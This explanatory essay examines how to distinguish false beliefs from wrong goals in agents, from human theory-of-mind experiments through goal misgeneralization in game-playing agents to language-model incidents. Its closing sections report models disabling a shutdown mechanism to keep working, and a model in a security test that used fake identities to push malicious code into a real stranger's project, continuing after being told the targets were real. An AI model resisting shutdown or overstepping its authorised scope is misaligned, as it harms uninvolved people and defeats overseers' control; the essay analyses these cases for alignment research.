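To test the model, they asked 16 people to rate the student's desires and initial beliefs in many such scenes. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings of desires and 0.76 with their ratings of beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, reported similar figures and compared the model with simpler ones:

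| Model | Correlation with people's ratings of desires | Correlation with people's ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Both papers describe 78 scenes and 17 participants and exclude one participant, so the 2017 figures are probably a new analysis of the same ratings. The 2011 paper analysed only 54 of the scenes because many participants found the unfinished paths confusing. The 2017 paper left out five scenes in which no combination of beliefs and desires made the route efficient.

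The model that assumes true beliefs did worse even at matching ratings of desires. Researchers still often make this assumption because it simplifies the calculation. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts with a formula for inferring goals and beliefs together, then assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly.

In the 2017 paper's second experiment, 176 participants knew what the agent wanted and had to infer what it had seen. The agent ranked three food carts, and either of its top two might be closed. In one scene, it looks at the north spot, then at the west spot, and returns north to eat. If the west spot had held its least favourite cart, it would have gone on to check the east. Participants concluded that its favourite cart was in the west but closed, and that its second choice was in the north. Across all the scenes, the model's estimates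 correlated with the participants' at 0.91.

The correlations in the first experiment measure agreement with people's judgments, not accuracy. The researchers designed the paths, so there was no real student whose desires could be used to check those judgments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may judge well in simple settings such as walking to food, where others plan efficiently. They add that people may also expect others to be rational in settings where others are not.

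### Several explanations for one route

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added temptation to this kind of model. Its agents can have false beliefs, and they also discount delayed rewards, dividing a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days about 3.4, so the agent plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

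In one scene, an agent takes a needlessly long route to a vegetarian café. It may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because it knows it would give in. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the agent may instead have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Under the model, both explanations remain possible, and the more confident the agent was that the noodle shop was open, the more it probably liked noodles. If the agent knew the shop was closed, the route gives no evidence of how much it likes noodles.

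Evans and colleagues showed this scene to 40 people and a similar one to 31 others, without telling them what the agent knew, and asked for explanations. In both scenes, the three kinds of explanation people gave most often were the three the model rated highest. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation for both people and the model. The model began with uniform probabilities over limited ranges of desires, credences and impatience, so its ratings depended partly on the ranges the researchers chose.

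In another test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because temptation could explain the visits to the doughnut shop. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the agent preferred the doughnut shop. Of 50 participants, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly divided. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that future work needs a better standard than human judgement.

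### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

Reddy and colleagues studied twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The researchers could reasonably assume that each player wanted to land safely. They also assumed that each player chose nearly the best actions according to a subjective model of the game's physics. They then searched for the physics under which the players' actions made the most sense, and found a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one.

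The players' true beliefs were unknown, so the researchers tested their estimate of those beliefs by using it to help the players. Their program worked out where the player expected each action to take the spacecraft, then chose an action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

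This supports the false-belief reading but doesn't prove it. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which may have made the game easier whatever the players believed. Reddy and colleagues note that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less thought. If so, better information wouldn't improve their play.

Economists have used a similar approach to study professional tennis. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025) assumed that servers want to win the game, which let the economists infer what servers believed from where they aimed. They found that most elite servers could have won more often with a different mix of serves. But if a player avoided one kind of serve to protect a sore shoulder, the economists would mistake that for a false belief about how likely that serve was to succeed.

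An investigator can also infer beliefs from what an agent has seen, without assuming anything about its goal. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs*, did this with video from several robots' cameras. In one example, a person puts a red cup in one room and someone else later moves it to another. The system tracks the cup and infers that the first person still thinks it is where they left it. This inference assumes that people keep a belief until they get information that contradicts it.

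Developers could use the medicine robot's camera recordings in the same way, to check whether it had any view of the left-hand cupboard after the move.

### Inferring both from the same behaviour

Inferring beliefs and goals at the same time is harder, even in a simulation. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, programmed an agent to look for food in two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and coloured lights gave unreliable hints about whether it was there. The agent could walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest. They gave it false beliefs about how the boxes worked. For example, food appeared in the first box with probability 0.15 at each step, but the agent thought it was 0.20. They also set how much reward the agent subtracted for walking and pressing buttons.

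From 5,000 steps of behaviour, their algorithm recovered values close to the agent's actual beliefs and costs. The estimated agent was too optimistic about finding food, but it also had a stronger dislike of pressing the button than the real agent, so the errors partly cancelled out and it didn't press too often. In simulation, the estimated agent behaved much like the real one. An investigator could therefore predict an agent well while getting both its beliefs and its desires slightly wrong.

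The algorithm only had to estimate a few numbers, because it was given the structure of the task, the fact that the agent understood this structure, and all the hints the agent saw. Wu and colleagues think the method could also detect more basic mistakes, such as a belief that the two boxes are connected, provided that the researchers include this possibility in advance.

Reddy and colleagues compared ways of inferring rewards from simulated users who were badly mistaken about how their controls worked. An algorithm that assumed the users understood the controls failed to recover their rewards. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance, but much worse than first learning the users' beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

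Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate both together without such tasks by assuming that the agent's beliefs are probably accurate. Their algorithm looks for the reward function and subjective model that maximize the average of:

log(probability of the agent's action) + λ × log(probability the agent gave to what happened next)

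The number λ sets how strongly the algorithm favours accurate beliefs. Wei and colleagues tested three values on a five-by-five grid, using 100 recorded paths from an expert who was trying to reach the top-right corner, which held all the true reward. With λ at 0.5, the algorithm assigned 91% of the reward to the corner and the two squares beside it, but with λ at 0.001 it assigned them only 39%. At the lower value, it also inferred that the expert believed in impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. Because λ was so low, the algorithm could explain the expert's choices by optimistic beliefs instead of reward.

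Nothing in this test gave the expert false beliefs, so the assumption that made the inference work was true. The same assumption could mislead an investigator who applied it to the medicine robot. Suppose the robot finds the right-hand cupboard empty. A robot that knew about the move would have given this result a probability of 0.95, while one that didn't would have given it 0.05. If both would have gone right, and the investigator has no other reason to prefer either explanation, the formula favours the wrong-goal reading by:

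(0.95 / 0.05)^λ = 19^λ

The same robot behaviour gives odds of about 4 to 1 when λ is 0.5, 19 to 1 when it is 1, and about six trillion to 1 when it is 10. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of priors for people with biased beliefs to future work.

They also tried their two algorithms on simulated walking and running robots, where one or both beat the competing methods in six of nine settings. This shows that the algorithms can train a capable robot from an expert's example, but not that they correctly separated the expert's reward from its beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a much larger project in which researchers inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route recommendations by 16–24%. That improvement also doesn't show that the researchers correctly separated the drivers' preferences from their beliefs.

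### How much a wrong assumption matters

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) contains a worst-case result much like Skalse and Abate's and a more encouraging one. In the worst case, when an agent can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of its behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof uses an artificial agent whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the investigator observes.

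They then proved that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model's predictions, provided that behaviour responds smoothly enough to reward. This roughly means that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. They found a simple navigation problem in which this natural-sounding condition fails.

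The guarantee can also be weak. For an agent with false beliefs about what its actions do, they bound the prediction error by:

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the assumed beliefs) / (1 − discount factor)²

With five actions, a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives 1,000 times the error in the assumed beliefs. An investigator would need to know the agent's beliefs extremely precisely to get a useful guarantee from it.

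The experimental results were better than these limits require. In one experiment, simulated agents crossed a grid where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. A modest reward was nearby, and a larger one was further away, past squares that could trap the agent. Some agents underestimated how often moves would go wrong and took the risky route. An observer who assumes these agents knew the risk can explain their choice only by overestimating how much they valued the distant reward. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the assumed beliefs led to small errors in the inferred reward, with no sudden jumps.

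They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, trained a program to imitate them, and had an algorithm infer where the landing pad was from the way the program flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had travelled far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they were good pilots might have mistaken this false belief for a wrong goal, thinking they were aiming for the place where they crashed. The inferred location became more accurate as the researchers made the algorithm's model of the pilot more like the real players.

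These results are encouraging for an investigator who already has a nearly correct model of the agent, but they do not show how to get one. Hong and colleagues assumed that enough data would identify the reward, and in each of their experiments the algorithm had only one unknown number to find. It never had to choose between a false belief and a different kind of goal. In the grid experiments of Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, the algorithms did have to learn how the agents planned, but this required either known rewards or an initial assumption that the agents were nearly rational.

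### Whether the assumptions suit a trained agent

With suitable assumptions, then, an algorithm can infer beliefs and goals together, sometimes accurately. But the researchers chose assumptions to suit people in familiar situations or programs they had written themselves. A trained agent may not meet them:

| Assumption | Why it is reasonable for the student | How it could fail for the medicine robot |
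|---|---|---|
| Extra steps have a cost | Walking takes time and energy | Its training may not have penalized detours |
| It notices what is in view | People rarely miss a truck in front of them | It may ignore part of the camera image |
| It remembers what it has seen | The walk takes only a few minutes | It may respond only to the current image |
| Its goal is on the observer's list | He has gone out to buy lunch | Training may have produced a goal nobody considered |

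The list of goals matters especially, because an algorithm can't infer a goal that its designers left out. If they include only desires for medicine of different strengths, it will attribute every trip to the wrong cupboard to a false belief or a random slip. If they add a desire to be at the right-hand cupboard, they must also decide, before seeing the robot fail, how probable that desire is. Experience with hungry students gives them little basis for that estimate.

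The robot might also stop at the empty cupboard because of how its training episodes ended, even if it wanted the medicine. If every episode ended when it opened that cupboard, it never had a chance to learn what to do next. An observer could then wrongly conclude that it only wanted to reach the cupboard.

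## Experiments on trained game-playing agents

The standard demonstrations of goal misgeneralization come from simple video games and mazes, in which researchers changed one detail after training and watched what the agent did. False beliefs can also explain most of these failures, but often only under untested assumptions.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, nothing else earns any, and the level ends when the agent gets it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

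When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the original agents had learned the goal "move right". But they also remark that such an agent "might not recognize the coin", which would be an error of recognition. An agent would also run past the coin if it wanted the coin but failed to recognize it without a wall beside it and expected to find it at the end of the level. The 2% result fits both explanations, since the extra levels could have taught the agents either to want the coin or to recognize it in other places.

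An agent that always runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured this in *CoinRun* with a program that only moved right and jumped at random. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, compared with 59.13% for a trained agent. They suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues, who ran the coloured-sphere experiment, trained their own CoinRun agent and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed its score. However, Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

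These checks suggest that the agents were mostly not aiming for the coin, but they don't show why. An agent that doesn't recognize the coin and one that doesn't want it will both pick it up only by accident.

The agent's behavior at the end of the level is more informative. Armstrong and colleagues show a trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible on the screen behind it. To explain this by a false belief, we have to assume that the agent can't recognize a coin in plain view and that it still expects one at a wall where there is none. The wrong-goal explanation requires neither assumption, so this behavior favors it, but only modestly. In training, the coin was always ahead of the agent and next to a wall, so the agent might be unable to recognize a coin anywhere else.

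### What the critic's estimates show

The CoinRun agent has two parts that share an image-processing network. The "actor" chooses actions. The "critic" estimates how much reward will follow, and training uses its estimates to improve the actor.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which parts of the image most affected the estimates and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

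It may seem that these estimates reveal what the agent wants, but a value estimate already combines what the agent expects with what it finds rewarding. Since a CoinRun level contains only one reward, the estimate is roughly:

value = probability of getting the reward × size of the reward

The exact formula also discounts later rewards slightly. Suppose the critic gives a value of 9 to an image of the end wall with no coin. That value could reflect a 90% probability of a reward worth 10, which would be a false belief, or certainty of reaching a wall worth 9 to the agent, which would be a wrong goal. As in Savage's framework, the two factors can't be recovered from their product. The coin's lack of effect is just as ambiguous, because the coin may be worth nothing to the agent, or the critic may not associate it with future reward.

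Training adjusts the critic to predict reward, so we could reasonably call a value of 9 a false prediction when no reward follows. But the same would be true of any agent whose critic gives a high value to the wrong place, so it isn't evidence that this agent has the intended goal.

The critic's value estimates also predict the actor's behavior poorly. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor seeking the states the critic valued most would have stopped there or come back. The agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

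This is strong evidence that the agent wasn't trying to reach the wall. The agent may still have wanted the coin, because if it expected the coin to be at the far right, it would also have had a reason to continue past an empty wall.

### When the goal is "get reward"

The false-belief reading is easier to defend if we describe the agent's goal as getting reward. In training, reward always came at the right-hand end, so an agent that wants reward and believes it still comes there will run past the coin.

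| Goal | Belief that would make the agent run past the coin | Is the belief true after the coin moves? |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | This way leads right | yes |
| Collect the coin | The coin is at the right-hand end | no |
| Get reward | Reward comes from reaching the right-hand end | no |

We can redescribe any case of goal misgeneralization in this way. Let R be the reward function used in training, and R′ the one the agent appears to pursue afterwards. An agent that wants R′ will behave like one that wants reward and believes that R′ determines how much it gets. If R and R′ agreed throughout training, nothing in training contradicted that belief. Because we can always redescribe an agent like this, we learn nothing about a particular agent by doing so unless the two descriptions make different predictions.

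An agent that wants reward also doesn't have the intended goal. The developers wanted the agent to collect coins and used reward to teach it to do so. If someone later gave 10 points for touching the wall, an agent that wanted reward would knowingly leave the coin behind.

Under the redescription, an agent that wants reward and can learn from missing rewards should change course when it discovers that none is coming. The CoinRun agent can't be tested this way because it sees only the screen and the researchers had stopped training it.

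The coloured-sphere agent is a better test, because it received its past rewards as an input and had learned to remember the correct order after its partner left. Yet it did far worse than a random policy when paired with the misleading partner. It may have wanted reward and never learned to treat penalties as evidence against a partner, but a goal of following the partner would explain the result without that assumption.

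Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that earned a point for each tree it chopped and never stopped training. The grid held at most ten trees. A new one grew with a probability of about 0.29 when there were nine, about 0.09 when there was one, and one in a million when there were none. As the agent became better at chopping, it cut down nearly everything and spent a long time earning almost nothing before it learned to leave enough trees standing. Shah and colleagues describe its earlier goal as chopping trees as fast as possible. A simpler explanation is that it wanted the points and didn't know how slowly trees grow back when few are left, since it had seldom seen the grid in that state. Its later improvement doesn't show which explanation is right, because training could have changed either its goal or its beliefs.

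The same problem affects a method that Armstrong and colleagues used to improve the CoinRun agent. Their algorithm compared images from training with images from the new levels, without any information about rewards there, and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. After a person chose the second and the agent trained on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The higher score is consistent with an agent that wanted reward and learned from the person's choice how to get it, but also with an agent that wanted to move right and got a new goal from that choice.

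### Cheese in a maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in the top-right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. It relied on location even when the cheese's position varied slightly in training, and stopped only when the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network trained on mazes with cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. They found that eleven channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, tracked the cheese's position.

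To check whether the network used this information, they replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's movements mainly through the information they carry about the cheese's position. This makes it less likely that an inability to see the cheese explains why the mouse goes to the corner.

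Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which it pursues. They could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner. A single goal and an uncertain belief could produce a similar pattern. Suppose the mouse wants reward and has learned that cheese near the corner provides it. The mouse might be less confident that cheese far from the corner does too, and so ignore that cheese more often.

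The straight-line distance to the cheese also mattered, even after accounting for the number of steps. The mouse may underestimate how long it takes to reach cheese that looks close, or it may be more attracted to nearby cheese. The evidence counts against the idea that the mouse fails to see the cheese, but it doesn't favour the view that the mouse has several goals over the view that it has one goal and a mistaken expectation.

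### Testing competence and the unintended goal separately

A low score in a changed maze could also mean that the mouse has become bad at mazes. To check this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how well their mice found the cheese in ordinary mazes, with the cheese in the corner. They also moved the cheese elsewhere and scored the mice on reaching the corner, using a reward function that was never part of training. Mice that did badly at finding moved cheese generally did well on both tests, so they were still competent and their behaviour served the unintended goal.

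These tests help rule out a capability failure but can't distinguish a false belief from a wrong goal. A mouse that believes the reward is in the corner will score as well on reaching the corner as a mouse that just wants to be there.

The network received separate grids showing the walls, the mouse and the cheese, so it couldn't mistake the cheese for part of the scenery. But it may not have learned to use the cheese grid. When the cheese was in the corner of every training maze, that grid never changed, and the network could do well without it.

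That excuse is weaker for mice that saw the cheese elsewhere in 1% of their training mazes. They saw roughly 15,000 such mazes over 200 million steps, yet standard training still produced mice that went to the corner. Supporters of either reading have to explain why so many examples didn't correct the false belief or the wrong goal. The mice lost little reward on average by going to the corner, which could explain either.

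### Colour or shape

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

The agent may have wanted a line and mistaken the yellow gem for one, but nobody tested whether it could tell lines from gems. A simpler explanation is that it had learned to go to yellow things. The training target was always a yellow line, so whether that goal is wrong depends on what the developers intended. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

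### Things that used to be useful

The keys and chests task rewards an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. Langosco and colleagues then provided twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The researchers concluded that its goal was to collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests.

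Yet in training there was a chest for every key. An agent that only wanted to open chests, and believed this was still true, would also collect every key. The detours would reduce its reward only slightly, because a reward lost just 0.1% of its value with each step of delay. Opening a chest 50 steps later reduced the reward for it by about 5%.

The agent also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to collect keys it already had, which were displayed as icons in the top-right corner of the screen. Wanting keys for their own sake can't fully explain this mistake, because the agent apparently also had a false belief about which keys it could still get.

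A better test would place the agent, holding one key, beside the last chest, with the spare keys far away. If it wants to open chests, it has no reason to leave this one closed, even if it believes there are more chests elsewhere. Walking away would therefore support the wrong-goal reading. The detours Langosco and colleagues observed also support it, though less clearly.

Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in which the false-belief reading is more convincing. Their agent earned points for collecting apples and lost them when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. In the longer test, it often destroyed all the monsters but still collected shields at the expense of apples. It could see that no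 monsters were left, but it had hardly ever experienced a world without them, so it might reasonably have expected more to appear. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which did include periods without monsters, didn't make this mistake.

To explain the behaviour by a wrong goal, we have to suppose that the agent valued shields for their own sake, although it had never earned a point for picking one up. The false-belief explanation only requires that the agent expected the conditions it was used to.

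### Whether a network without memory has beliefs

The networks that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory, so each action depended only on the current image. The CoinRun agent couldn't remember a coin that had gone off the screen, or that it had already looked for one at the wall. Any belief it had that reward was at the right-hand end was built into the network's fixed weights, so no experience after training could change it. Attributing this belief to the agent doesn't help us predict anything that we couldn't predict from "it moves right". In this respect the agent resembles the stubborn robot, and there may be no fact about whether it has a false belief or a wrong goal.

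Adding memory doesn't necessarily help. The CoinRun agent that Shah and colleagues trained had memory and still ran past the coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent never needed to remember that the coin wasn't there.

The maze network more plausibly has beliefs, at least about what it currently observes, because eleven of its channels change with the cheese's position and influence where the mouse goes. Mini and colleagues could often redirect the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. They describe the channels as representing a goal. The edit could have made the mouse want to go to a new place, but it could equally have made the mouse believe there was cheese there.

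One way to tell a belief from a desire is to check whether the same internal state can serve different goals. A person who believes there is cheese in the kitchen will go there if hungry, but stay away if the smell makes them ill. If the same channels guided a mouse towards cheese in one task and away from it in another, they would look more like a belief. This network learned only one task, so it can't provide that evidence.

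### Planners with beliefs that researchers can check

Some agents have separate parts for predicting and for choosing, which makes their beliefs easier to identify. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) studied agents that imagine possible situations, choose one as a target and then try to reach it. Some imagined situations are impossible, but the agent may still treat them as reachable and plan a route through them.

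The researchers tested this in a grid game where the agent must find a sword and a shield before it can defeat a monster. The agent can't put either item down, yet in one example an agent that already had both planned to win by first reaching a situation in which it had neither. The game was small enough to calculate which situations the agent could reach. For one type of planner, about 3% of the imagined targets could never occur in the game, and about 5% could occur but couldn't be reached from where the agent was.

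Zhao and colleagues then added a network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach each target. In training, the network counts the steps to targets the agent reaches and treats a target as infinitely far away if the episode ends first. They also trained it on targets from other episodes and on ones the agent had only imagined, so that it would learn to recognize impossible targets. With this addition and the same reward for completing the task, the agents chose impossible targets much less often and did better in new versions of the game.

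The false-belief reading has direct support here because the researchers know what the estimates are supposed to mean, can compare them with the true distances and can improve them without changing the reward. An observer who saw only the agent's movements might have concluded that it wanted to be at the place it was heading for. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports similar improvements for a second type of planner, which strings several targets together, so that one impossible target ruins the whole plan. The tests of that planner used an 8-by-8 grid because it failed so often on the original 12-by-12 grid that the results were hard to analyse.

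The extra network learned alongside the rest of the agent, so these experiments don't show what would happen if someone corrected an agent's beliefs after training. They also provide little evidence about the CoinRun agent, which has no separate part for judging what it can reach.

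## Investigations of language models: changing what the model believes

Investigators can describe a language model's situation to it in plain words and then see whether it still misbehaves. They could not tell the CoinRun agent that the coin had moved, because it received only images. If the language model still misbehaves, this suggests a wrong goal only if the model believed the new information and used it when it acted. The same condition applied to the robot that saw the medicine on the left.

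### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that their machine might shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and kept working. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 of Palisade's trials with thirteen models and reports that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did this. One possible explanation is that these models want to keep running.

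Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda re-examined this behaviour in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted, and concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it saw as its main goal. When they added to the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

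This result favours the false-belief reading, with the false belief being about what the user wanted. It is weaker evidence that the model attaches no value to staying on. Let q be the model's credence that the user wants the shutdown to come first, and c the value it gives to respecting that wish. Let g be the value of finishing the problems, and s the value of continuing to run for its own sake. The model resists if:

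g + s > q × c

Suppose c is 10 and the original instructions leave q at 0.3. A model with g = 4 and s = 0 resists, since 4 is more than 3, and so does a model with g = 0 and s = 4. Once the instructions raise q to 1, both comply, since 4 is less than 10. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro cared less about finishing and staying on combined than about a clear instruction. To measure s alone, researchers could leave the instructions unclear but let the model finish every problem before the warning. A model that only wanted to finish would then have no reason to resist.

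Palisade's results suggest that misunderstanding doesn't fully explain every model's resistance. Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed. The models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. If the models had only been unsure which instruction mattered more, putting this one in the more authoritative place should have made them more likely to obey it.

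### An attack on a stranger's project

A more serious case began in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. The models also had access to the real internet, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) by Anthropic, the model's developer.

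In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the test, and used fake identities to press for its approval. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real harm. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI did not yet know "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

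A model could have good reason to hold such a belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which a Claude model broke into real systems. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Its belief was therefore false but reasonable at the start. In AISI's worst case, Mythos 5 reached the conclusion through its own reasoning.

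XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions for some of AISI's challenges also mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. A model that finds every permitted route blocked might reasonably wonder whether the designers had planned another way in. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 turned to the stranger's project only after permitted methods had failed, which suggests that it attacked to get the flag and not for the sake of attacking.

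Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic considered the conduct severe because the model used fake identities to submit malicious code. The dishonesty doesn't by itself favour either a wrong goal or a false belief as the explanation, since an attacker in a simulation may also have to deceive simulated defenders.

### Replaying the attack with better information

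In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested whether correcting the model's beliefs would have stopped it from submitting the malicious code. When the record of a task grows too long, the system replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers edited a summary from just before the submission and let Mythos 5 resume for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access produced the responses to its actions, so the replays could not hurt anyone.

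The researchers first replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added clarifications in varying combinations, running 25 replays with none, 25 with two, and so on up to 16. The clarifications included statements that the model was on the live public internet, that the targets were outside the authorised scope, that its actions would affect real people, and that the attack would not lead to the flag even if it succeeded. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

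After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, yet it went on attacking just as often. With all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 replays, counting harmful actions it attempted or prepared as well as those it completed. This is unlikely to be chance, since a model with an 89% chance of continuing in each replay would continue in all 25 only about 5% of the time.

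The researchers then added a section stating that the people were real and out of scope, and that the model must not attack them. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 replays, which they find concerning. But the ban stopped the attack in the other 22, so Mythos 5 could evidently act on what the summary said. It responded much more to an order not to attack than to the facts that made attacking wrong.

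We would expect that pattern from a model that wants to complete its task and obey explicit orders but gives little weight to harming strangers. A model with better priorities would attack only if it were almost certain that nobody was real. If the flag has a value of 1, harm to an uninvolved person has a value of −100, and the model's credence that the person is real is r, then the attack is worth at most 1 − 100r, which is positive only if r is below 0.01. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, but anyone who thinks that harming a stranger is far worse than failing an exercise will get a similar answer. To explain the attack by a false belief alone, we would have to suppose that 16 clarifications left Mythos 5 almost certain that the maintainer, the person in charge of the project, wasn't real.

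The evidence from the replays is less clean because the edited summary still contained a ranked list of next steps, most of which continued the attack. The model therefore received notes, apparently its own, that described the victims as real but also planned to attack them. Mythos 5 sometimes noticed this contradiction while reasoning. It may have followed the plan because it assumed it had already dealt with these objections. The researchers could test this by keeping all 16 clarifications and leaving the list of next steps blank.

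The clarifications might also have had more effect if Mythos 5 had received them at the start of the task. XenoSpectrum reports that models attacked less when they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once an attack had begun. The clarifications simulated information that Mythos 5 could have found earlier, but it received them in a summary of an attack already under way.

### Saying that an attack would cause harm and attacking anyway

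Observers can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour once they know what it believes, so the wrong-goal interpretation of these replays depends heavily on what the model's answers reveal about its beliefs. Mythos 5 answered the questions outside the task, and the belief it expressed there may not have guided its actions during the task.

A direct question draws attention to something the model might otherwise never consider. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in 11% to 57% of the replays in which models attacked, depending on the model. In the rest, the model's written reasoning didn't mention harm to real people. Such a model may have the right information and fail to use it, like the maze-walking model that correctly reported a wall and then moved into it. But overlooking harm isn't much of a defence, because a person who cared about strangers would be inclined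 to ask whether an attack might hurt one.

The answers may also be insincere, or may just be the kind that training rewards. Davidson's third unknown, meaning, matters here too, because an investigator must decide what a model means by "real". The wording of the question affected the results. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison said that it would and often attacked anyway. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all from Anthropic. A model that thinks there is a 30% chance that the maintainer is real might cautiously answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and the investigator couldn't learn the 30% figure from either answer.

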